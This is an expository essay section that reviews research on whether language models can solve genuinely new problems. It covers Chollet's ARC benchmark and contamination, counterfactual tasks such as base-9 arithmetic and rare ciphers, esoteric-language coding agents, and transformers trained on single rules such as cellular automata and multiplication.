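These definitions leave out how much help a system had from the people who built it. That help is central to François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which introduced the ARC puzzles. Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, as a spam filter does with new email. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers didn't foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before, and in 2019 Chollet thought that only living things had shown it.

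Chollet also separates what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. A tic-tac-toe program can win the first game it plays if its programmer has written down the right reply to every position. Each position is new to the program, but the programmer has already solved the game. ARC Prize still follows him on this point, and its definition of AGI requires a system to adapt to problems that the system's developers did not anticipate.

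Chollet's reason is that developers can "buy" skill by supplying knowledge or training data. In the 2025 ARC competition, for example, the winners used hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). The test puzzles were new to their system, but its developers knew what sort of puzzle to expect.

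Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Simplified, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))

The average covers a range of tasks, which may be weighted differently, so a system has no score until someone specifies the range. Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that a learner could not get from the best solution to the training examples alone. It is zero if whatever works in training also works in the test. Priors are the parts of the solution the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that could produce the required skill.

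By this standard, if a model needs 7,200 practice games to play Wordle as well as a beginner who has just read the rules, the model is less intelligent at that task than the beginner, unless the beginner's years of reading and spelling make up the difference. A language model's pretraining could count as experience, or as a prior if measurement starts when a user presents a new task. Experience and priors are both in the denominator, so either way pretraining lowers the score to the extent that it contains the solution.

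Chollet defines difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of shortest programs. Nobody can calculate these lengths in general, so nobody can apply his formula directly to a model. Not everyone accepts his definition of intelligence as efficient learning, either. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to it. The definition mainly supports the critics' complaint that models need too much training, which is separate from the complaint that they fail.

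### Trying to prove that a problem is new

Researchers need to know what a model was trained on to tell whether a problem is new to it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* argued in 2022 that developers often kept the training data of large models private, which made it hard to judge whether the models' impressive examples showed generalisation. Some developers had begun to release their data, but the developers of the strongest models mostly still don't. This makes it difficult to rule out contamination, where test problems or close copies of them appear in the training data. Even with access to the data, a search for exact copies would miss a translated problem or a puzzle with the names changed.

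One remedy is to write tasks by hand and keep them secret, as ARC Prize does. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 fully private test tasks and another 120 that are "semi-private". Testing a commercial model on the semi-private tasks means sending them to the company's servers, so the tasks could leak. Secrecy also helps little if the public practice tasks closely resemble the hidden ones.

Researchers can also invent rules that no existing text contains. But the new rules usually have familiar parts, and developers can write similar ones once they know the format. This is especially easy if the researchers generated the tasks with a program, because a similar program can produce any amount of training data.

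Disguising a known problem takes less work, but it can add new difficulties. Some disguised versions of blocksworld replaced ordinary terms with random strings of letters and digits. Others used English words in strange ways, so that one object could "feast" another. Egg Syntax objected in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that this strange usage conflicts with a language model's deepest knowledge, its knowledge of how English works, and that people would find the random strings nearly incomprehensible too. A model may score lower on such a test partly because the descriptions are harder to read, as well as because the reasoning is less familiar.

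Problems written after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training data, if the cutoff is accurate. The cutoff OpenAI gave for GPT-4 applied to only "most" of its data. Such problems also stop being new once developers train the next model, and many differ from older ones only in their date. Each day's Wordle is more recent than any model's training data, but the answer usually comes from a list that has been on GitHub for years.

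Novelty is much easier to guarantee for a system with no earlier training. *ARC Prize 2025* describes one called CompressARC, a tiny network with 76,000 weights. It starts from random values for each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, and it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. CompressARC isn't a language model, and although each puzzle was new to it, its designers knew the benchmark's format and built the network to suit it.

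### Contamination in the ARC puzzles

Chollet, Knoop and their co-authors also found signs that leading language models had become familiar with ARC. Their test software presents each grid as rows of numbers and doesn't mention ARC or colours. But in its chain of thought, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

This is strong evidence that the model's training data contained ARC material. It doesn't show that the data contained the hidden test tasks, because the public tasks use the same colours. The researchers call the effect a new form of overfitting, in which a model does well on hidden tasks because they are similar to public ones. They could not determine whether it was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

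One possible check is to compare scores on successive versions of the benchmark. Vahdati and colleagues report that systems of every type scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, which they see as a fundamental weakness in combining rules. Gemini 3 Deep Think is an exception in their figures for early 2026, with over 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is also harder by design, so a lower score on it doesn't necessarily mean that contamination inflated the ARC-AGI-1 score. Vahdati and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much higher scores reflect better reasoning and how much they reflect contamination or tuning to the benchmark.

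In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and his co-authors also make the broader claim that a model's ability to reason depends on how well its training data cover the subject. They think current methods can reliably automate a task if the pretraining data cover it well enough and there is some way to check the answers. They cite models' progress on ARC-AGI-2, their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and their perfect score at that year's ICPC, a programming contest.

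All these successes came in subjects with plenty of training data, so they are consistent with the claim, but they are equally consistent with the view that models have learned to reason in general. To tell the two apart, researchers would need tasks with checkable answers and little coverage in the training data, and a measure of that coverage that doesn't depend on how well the models do. Chollet and his co-authors provide no such measure. They also state that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way, but they offer no test of this.

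### What is new to people

Egg Syntax gives seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe as an example of a problem that is new to people. The ordinary game has 9 squares and 8 winning lines. With three positions along each of seven dimensions, the board has 3⁷ = 2,187 cells and (5⁷ − 3⁷) ÷ 2 = 37,969 winning lines. That is far too many for a person to keep track of mentally, though a short program can check every line almost instantly.

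Unfamiliarity is only part of the difficulty, since a player could understand the game perfectly and still lose because they can't remember enough. Similarly, a model that fails at a long multiplication may have learned the method but failed to keep track of the steps. Samiei and colleagues maintain that people can reliably multiply numbers of any length, given enough attention and working memory, but few people have enough to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. A fair comparison would let the person use paper and the model use a chain of thought.

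Novelty also depends on who is solving the problem. Latvian Wordle was difficult for chat models, but the people surveyed played it daily. ARC puzzles rely on ideas about objects, shapes and counting that children usually acquire before the age of four. People see the puzzles as coloured pictures, while the models that ARC Prize tests receive rows of numbers. A puzzle's rule may be equally new to both, but the format suits people much better.

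Even so, people don't find the puzzles easy. Vahdati and colleagues report that more than 400 people took part in the tests for ARC-AGI-2, and the average participant scored 60%. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, though its training had probably given it more practice with the format than most of the participants had.

### Naming the hard problems in advance

Nobody outside the companies that train the models can inspect most of the training data, so critics can defend the claim that models fail out of distribution whatever the result. They can call a problem out of distribution if a model fails it, and suppose that the training data included something similar if the model succeeds. Used this way, the claim is true by definition and can't predict which problems a model will fail.

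Critics can avoid this by committing to a testable prediction beforehand. Victor Taelin did so with his A::B challenge and was soon proved wrong. Egg Syntax's forecasts about ARC could also be proved wrong, and they came with a suggested limit of 10,000 model calls per puzzle. Egg Syntax conceded, however, that the forecast about original AI research had no clear test.

ARC also largely passes this test, since its designers fix the tasks and the scoring before a new model attempts them. When scores rose, the designers acknowledged that reasoning models have some "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and attributed part of the rise to overfitting. The colour names are independent evidence of overfitting. The designers' further claim, that models can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they know, is harder to test because almost any score would fit it without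 a measure of distance.

How the designers choose tasks also limits what an early failure can show. They look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and they still do so for ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. Poor scores at launch show that such tasks exist, but not how often models fail at new problems in general, because the designers deliberately left out tasks that models already do well.

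Researchers can define novelty most precisely when they control the training data. Some remove particular grammatical constructions from the training text, then test whether the model can handle them. This is too expensive to do with the largest models. Researchers studying those models can instead claim in advance that one version of a problem is much rarer in ordinary text than another. Addition in base 9 is surely rarer than addition in base 10, even if nobody can prove that a model has never seen an example.

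## Familiar problems with altered rules or wording

The critics' second premise is that some problems require reasoning, not just recalled knowledge. A correct answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned or recalled. For example, a model that has read millions of sums in base 10 might add 27 and 62 by a general method or remember the answer.

Researchers use counterfactual tasks to try to tell whether a model follows a general method or relies on memory. They take a problem that models solve well and change one of its rules or its wording. They explain the change in the prompt and keep the reasoning it requires the same. Accuracy should stay about the same if the model follows a general method and fall if it relies on memory. The size of the drop then measures how much the model relies on memory, as long as the altered problem isn't harder for some other reason. Most disputes about these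 experiments are about whether that condition holds.

### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, write the correct answer to a problem as f_w(x), where f is the task, x is the input, and w is the "world", meaning the conditions assumed in the task. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w is the number base, which is almost always 10 in ordinary text. A counterfactual task has the same f but a different w.

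Column addition works the same way in any base b. Starting from the right, you add the two digits in each column and any carry to get s. You then write down the remainder when s is divided by b, and carry the whole part of s/b to the next column.

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. The right-hand column gives 9 and the left-hand column gives 8, with nothing to carry.

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8. The right-hand column again adds up to nine, but nine is now a full group, so we write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, which is 9², or 100 in base 9.

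Only the base, b, changed between the two calculations. A model that repeats the memorized base-10 answer will reply 89, which isn't a possible number in base 9. Some sums don't show whether a model is repeating a base-10 answer or calculating in base 9, since 12 + 13 is 25 in both bases.

Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks, each with an ordinary and an altered version. One altered version was to run programs in a form of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Another was to judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. Others involved retuned guitars, melodies in unusual keys and upside-down drawings. They tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and three other models of that time, with and without a request to think step by step.

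A model might fail such a task because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, the researchers also asked an easier question that depended on the same rule, such as which number follows a given number in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

The models consistently did worse on the altered tasks, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks, they still did better than random guessing. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop D, a popular alternative. Both patterns suggest that how often a rule appears in the training text matters more than how different it is from the usual one.

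Worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-4 somewhat, but even with 16 of them a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the last few examples added little.

Wu and colleagues admit that the altered tasks may be slightly harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are a little longer on average. Such small differences can hardly explain a fall to nearly zero. The extra difficulty is a more serious concern for melodies, because a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. That extra step could account for some of the errors.

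### Common and rare ciphers

Ciphers allow a cleaner comparison. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The reader decodes a message by moving every letter back by the same number of places, whatever that number is.

People use some shifts far more than others. Internet forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. McCoy, Yao and colleagues confirmed in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (October 2024) that these are the three most common shifts in a large collection of web text. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common as a shift of 12, though it is no easier to decode.

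When asked to decode messages whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet by 1 to 25 places, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got at least half right for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and under 3% for each of the other 22. Claude 3 Opus decoded some of the rare shifts well, so it seems to have had a more general method, but its accuracy still jumped at 13.

The experiment also shows an effect of the answer itself. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

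P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer matches the coded message, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text in general. For a cipher with a known shift, only one answer matches, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But when a model's estimate of the match is uncertain, its answer will lean towards likely text. In one case, the correct answer was that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

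In their prompts, the researchers asked for an answer without any written reasoning. When they let GPT-4 reason step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better with common shifts and likely sentences. The researchers claim that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, but they explicitly don't claim that the models can't do the rare ones.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their earlier tests with o1-preview. Earlier models had been much worse at making acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters. o1-preview scored 99.9% and 100% on the two versions. Its scores on the common and rare versions of the other tasks were also similar.

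Differences are hard to detect when scores are this close to 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. When the encoded messages were less likely sentences, it decoded a shift of 13 better than the rarer shift of 12. It also used far more tokens on the rarer shift, even where its accuracy was about the same. The model was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

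Reasoning training therefore seems to have removed most of the disadvantage on rare tasks, but not the bias toward likely text. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how 2026 models perform.

### What a partial drop shows

Suppose a model is tested on two-digit sums whose answers differ between base 10 and base 9, and it gets 98% right in base 10 and 81% right in base 9. Guesses would almost never be right, and remembered base-10 answers would always be wrong in base 9. The model must therefore have some method that works in base 9, unless it has also memorised many base-9 sums.

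The drop of 17 points is harder to interpret. The model may have remembered some of its base-10 answers. It may also have used the same method in both bases and made more slips in base 9, which it had practised less. If it gets each column right 99% of the time in base 10 and 90% of the time in base 9, and the slips are independent, it will get two columns right 98% of the time in base 10 (0.99²) and 81% of the time in base 9 (0.90²). With four columns, the scores will be 96% and 66%.

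In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues found that as numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases. They took this as a sign of memorisation, because a longer sum is no harder for a model that remembers the answer. But the calculation above produces the same pattern without any remembered answers.

So a partial drop in performance shows that a skill depends on familiarity, but not that the model was only reciting on the familiar task. Wu and colleagues largely agree. They describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum, and note that models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too.

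The errors can help decide between the explanations. A model that slips occasionally should produce nearly correct answers. For the rare ciphers, GPT-4 often produced famous quotations instead. It decoded one sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This suggests it had no working method for that shift, at least when it had to answer immediately.

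### Disguised plans and reworded sums

"Mystery Blocksworld" keeps every rule of the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld and changes only the names, so that picking up a block is called "attack". An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that o1-preview scored 52.8% with misleading words but 37.3% with random strings. If the main difficulty were the conflict with ordinary English that Egg Syntax objected to, random strings should have been easier, so misleading meanings are not the whole problem. Random strings are also harder to keep track of, though, which may partly explain the lower score.

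The same paper shows that o1-preview also struggled with longer plans, which leave more room for mistakes. It solved only about 24% of larger blocksworld problems, which used the ordinary names but needed at least 20 moves.

Newer models do better. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on several kinds of planning problem. When the problems used ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. All three models did worse when the names were disguised, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models.

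Researchers have done something similar with GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics word problems for primary-school pupils. Models may have seen many of its questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of numbers to another. The strongest models' scores hardly changed, and GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and the new questions.

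The researchers then added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of those from the last day are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65% for the weakest models and by about 17 points for o1-preview.

The first change tests familiarity fairly directly, because a method that works for one set of numbers should work for another. The second also tests whether the solver recognises that a detail is irrelevant. School textbook questions rarely include useless numbers, so a pupil might also assume that the five kiwis matter. The fall shows that models were easily misled, but it is weaker evidence that they had memorised the original questions.

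### Letter-string analogies

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string changes and must make the matching change to another. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 and university students a range of analogy problems, including many of this type. GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most of them. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text, although nobody had trained GPT-3 for these problems.

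Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the familiar order of the alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they shuffled some of the letters and printed the new alphabet in the prompt. In other problems, they replaced the letters with symbols. For example, suppose that E and M change places, so that the alphabet begins:

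a b c d m f g h i j k l e n

Now "a b c d" becomes "a b c m", and "i j k l" should become "i j k e". The last letter still moves one place along, but the solver has to look up the next letter in the new list.

Lewis and Mitchell tested people as well as GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The people did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did much worse. This supports the critics better than most counterfactual studies do, because the people's results show that the altered problems weren't much harder in themselves.

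The altered problems may still have been harder for a language model than for a person. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to work out each letter's position in a list by counting. Language models were already known to count badly, and counting is a different skill from reasoning by analogy. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems at close to the human level.

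The disagreement is partly about what the code contributed. A program can find the letter after L in a shuffled list, but the rule that the last letter should move one place along has to be written into it. GPT-4 had to discover that rule and express it as a program, which supports Webb, Holyoak and Lu's claim that GPT-4 could recognize the analogy.

However, the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study could apply the rule without writing a program, and the models often couldn't. The two results are compatible, because GPT-4 seems to have understood many of the analogies but couldn't reliably keep track of letter positions in an unfamiliar alphabet.

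### Programming in obscure languages

The same question about tools arises in *EsoLang-Bench*, for which Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. They asked five models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages, which programmers invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single character. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Befunge-98 programs are two-dimensional grids, and Shakespeare programs are written as the dialogue of a play. Unlambda builds everything out of a few basic functions.

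All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can, but they are very rare. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, Python has about 685,000 tagged projects, Brainfuck has about 2,000 and Shakespeare has 11.

The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any esoteric language was 9 of the 80 (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, with its reasoning effort set very high and up to five rounds of feedback from running its code. No model solved any problems in Whitespace. The prompts included documentation for each language, and adding three solved examples raised scores by less than one point on average.

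Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models hit a ceiling because they had seen so little of these languages in training. But Brainfuck was designed to be difficult, and people also find it harder than Python. They reply that models can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so difficulty alone can't explain such low scores. This reply is weak because finding the clever idea that an Olympiad problem requires is a different kind of difficulty from writing thousands of Brainfuck symbols without a mistake. Sharma and Chopra concede that only an experiment with an invented language, matched for complexity, could show that rarity is the cause.

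Three months later, the same group published results that changed the picture. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems in four of the languages to coding agents. These are models with software that lets them edit files and run programs. The agents could test their code as often as they liked, and had three attempts at each problem's hidden tests. An earlier agent test on the EsoLang-Bench website had reached only 13.8% in Brainfuck. The new results were very different:

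| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best result from prompts | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 15% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70% |

GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% in Whitespace without further training. The earlier score therefore measured what the model could do with a few attempts and little feedback, and was wrongly taken as a limit on what it could learn about the language.

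The agents' scores also weren't consistently higher in the more common languages. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four, yet Sonnet 4.6 did worst in it, as did the six agents in the study on average. How hard Brainfuck is to write seems to matter more than how many examples of it exist.

Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among the strongest agents, often avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 themselves. They wrote Python programs that produced the code, tested the result and reused the useful parts on later problems. Nobody had told them to do this. To add two whole numbers, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a working program of 24,500 characters.

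When the researchers banned such generators, GPT-5.4 fell from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. Even writing Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4 solved far more problems than it had from prompts alone. The generators did turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one and let the agents rely on their knowledge of Python. But good programmers would probably do the same, and a generator works only if the agent understands what each Brainfuck command does.

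Weaker agents needed more than the idea of writing generators. Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 Brainfuck problems after the researchers told it to write generators and explained how. It solved 64 when they also gave it a small library of working Python parts, with no solved problems in it. With the same library, Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, went from 4 to 7. The library helped much only when the model could already combine the parts into a working program.

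The only human comparison in *EsoLang-Bench* is informal. One author wrote solutions to most of the problems in the esoteric languages, using the documentation and an interpreter. The paper doesn't report how long this took. The author's working conditions were much closer to the agents' than to those of a model with five attempts, so the agents' scores are fairer to compare with human ability.

### Familiar content in human reasoning

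Counterfactual tasks rest on the idea that a true reasoner follows the logic of a problem whatever its content. People often don't, as the psychologist Peter Wason showed in the 1960s with a puzzle about four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The player must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other.

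The correct choice is D and 7. The 7 matters because a D on its other side would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 3 could break it, yet many people choose the 3 and ignore the 7. Only about one person in ten gets the puzzle right.

Most people do much better when a puzzle with the same logic is about drinking instead of letters and numbers. In a version by Griggs and Cox (1982), the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show beer, cola, 16 and 22. About three quarters of the students correctly chose to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

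*Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) compared models with people on this puzzle and two other kinds of logic problem. Models and people were both more accurate when the logical answer was also believable. In Wu and colleagues' logic task, models likewise did better when more of the premises were true in the real world. Wu and colleagues wrote that a robust model should be unaffected by this, but the 2022 study found a similar effect in people.

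A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar content therefore can't show by itself that models lack an ability people have. The critics need to show that models lose more accuracy than people do when both face the same change. Neither *Reasoning or Reciting?* nor *Embers of Autoregression* made this comparison. Wu and colleagues expected people to cope with the new rules if they had enough time. McCoy and colleagues suspected that people depend less on familiarity than models do, because people can use working memory to apply a general method. But they also cited evidence that people read likely sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised.

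Lewis and Mitchell found that people handled shuffled alphabets far better than GPT-4 did. This directly supports the critics, but it applies to models from 2023 that had no reasoning training and could not use code.

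## What transformers learn when trained on one rule

Lewis and Mitchell could choose the alphabets they showed to GPT-4, but they couldn't inspect the text OpenAI had trained it on. Researchers who train a model themselves can teach it a single rule, choose every example, and then test it on cases they know were missing from its training. This lets them test the critics' fourth premise, that transformers fail on new problems or need far more training than people do, without arguing about which problems were new to the model.

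### Cellular automata

Krishnan tried this in 2024 with elementary cellular automata. An elementary automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, which all change at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a list of eight outputs defines the whole automaton. This is the list for Rule 110, which gets its name from the bottom row, because 01101110 is 110 in binary:

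| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the row 00010, with zeros beyond the edges, the third cell and its neighbours form the pattern 001, so the cell becomes 1. The fourth cell has the pattern 010 and stays 1. The fifth has 100 and the first two have 000, so all three stay 0. The new row is 00110.

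Krishnan fine-tuned a GPT model on rows of 32 cells. It learned Rule 28, and seemed to learn Rules 90 and 110, but only after he removed all words from the examples and left the binary digits. It then failed on rows of 64 and 96 cells. It also failed to learn Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a two-dimensional grid has eight neighbours, even on an 8×8 grid. The small transformers he trained from scratch couldn't learn even very easy elementary rules. He concluded that the models had not found the short list of rules behind the examples, although a child could carry out the process.

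This work was informal, and Krishnan published no accuracy figures or training-set sizes. He accepted that a bigger model or more fine-tuning might succeed. One of his small transformers couldn't learn a simple equation until he added tokens to mark the start and end, so details of the set-up may have caused some of the other failures.

A random row of 32 cells usually contains all eight patterns, so a person who knew that only neighbours matter could often work out the whole rule from one example. The model did not have this knowledge, and its examples were consistent with any rule that works this way for the first 32 cells and differently after that. This makes its failure on longer rows less surprising. People expect a rule to be the same everywhere along the row, and the experiments below are largely about what makes a transformer behave as if this were true.

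Later work overturned Krishnan's result on the Game of Life. In a 2024 blog post, Sidney Radcliffe described a very simple transformer that learned the game perfectly from examples. Its attention learned to gather information from the 3×3 block around each cell, as a programmer would have designed it to do. *LifeGPT* (Berkovich and Buehler, 2024) trained a larger transformer that predicted the next state of a 32×32 grid almost without error. Both results mainly concern new starting positions rather than larger grids, so they don't settle whether transformers can handle longer rows.

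### Multiplication from familiar fragments

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined more carefully what a model learns from examples of a procedure. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and the researchers wanted to know whether it just lacked practice.

"Faith and Fate" describes each problem as a graph of the numbers used to solve it, with arrows from each number to the results that depend on it. To work out 7 × 49, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write 3 and carry 6. Then you multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and write the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Multiplying longer numbers makes the graph deeper, with more steps in a chain, and wider, with more partial results to keep track of.

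The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering most of the possible problems up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The same happened with logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and with a problem about choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing any two that are next to each other.

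They then trained the model on examples that showed all the working, which they called a scratchpad. The model was again nearly perfect within the range of its training and failed completely on deeper or wider problems. They also continued training long after its accuracy had levelled off, because some networks suddenly learn a general method late in training, an effect called "grokking". This cost about $90,000 and did not improve its results on larger problems.

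To find out how the model got its correct answers, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the partial calculations in each test problem had appeared in training. Partial calculations from problems the model got right had appeared much more often than those from problems it got wrong. They concluded that the model was matching fragments of calculations it had seen, without learning the procedure that connects them.

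This evidence is suggestive, but a model with a general method might also be more accurate on steps it had practised more. The written working is stronger evidence. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, which the scratchpad training didn't include, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed working with at least one mistake. The model can't have got those answers by following its own working correctly. Dziri and colleagues suggest it may have remembered some of them from pretraining.

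They also gave a mathematical argument that transformers will fail on long problems. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and returns from a wrong result to a right one with probability at most c. If s_n is the probability of being right after n steps, then:

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s_{n−1} + c

As n grows, this limit approaches c/(c + ε). With a 1% error rate, it is about 9% if the chance of recovery is 0.1%, and 98% if the chance is 50%. The argument therefore depends on whether a model can notice and repair its mistakes, which these examples had not taught GPT-3 to do. The formula would apply equally to a person who made mistakes at the same rate and never checked for them, because nothing in it is specific to transformers.

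### Combining parts that the model already knows

A person who knows how to jump and understands "walk twice" can follow the instruction "jump twice" the first time they hear it. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can do the same, using an artificial language called SCAN. The networks had to translate commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. In one test, the training data contained many combinations of the other verbs, but "jump" appeared only by itself. The networks got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right, although they were almost perfect when the researchers held out commands at random.

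Those were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported much better results in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a small, ordinary transformer on a long series of tiny artificial languages. Each language gave the words different meanings, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to learn to work them out from a few examples in the input. Training on many tasks to get better at learning new ones is called meta-learning.

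The network then got roughly 80% of the answers right on a new language of made-up words, about the same as people, and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. The change in the training data also let a version trained for SCAN handle the new "jump" commands almost perfectly, but that version still failed when the correct output was longer than any in training.

Learning to combine parts can also take a lot of training data. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues measured how much, using four tasks. In one, PEN, the model follows a chain of words in which the last two characters of each word match the first two of the next, and outputs only the word to the right of each word in the chain. For the input "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql", the chain goes from "ab" to "ab4fq", so the answer is "xy wv7ql". In the real problems,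 the words on the right also matched one another, to mislead a model that followed the wrong chain.

The researchers trained a LLaMA model with 150 million weights from scratch on PEN and on simpler tasks that each used some of the same operations, such as copying words or following the chain. The model learned all the simpler tasks, but practice on them did not significantly help it learn PEN. It needed about a million examples for PEN, roughly ten times as many as for all the simpler tasks together. The other three tasks, which included multiplication, also needed more data than their parts did. The researchers note that the million examples contained about six times as many tokens as the number of words a typical 13-year-old has heard.

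The most important steps in PEN are finding each word in the chain, which the model must do without writing the words down. When the researchers gave a smaller model extra training signals for those words, it learned PEN from 300,000 examples. That was still more examples than the simpler tasks required, but the larger model, trained on the same number without the extra signals, solved none of the problems.

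### Learning a Sudoku technique

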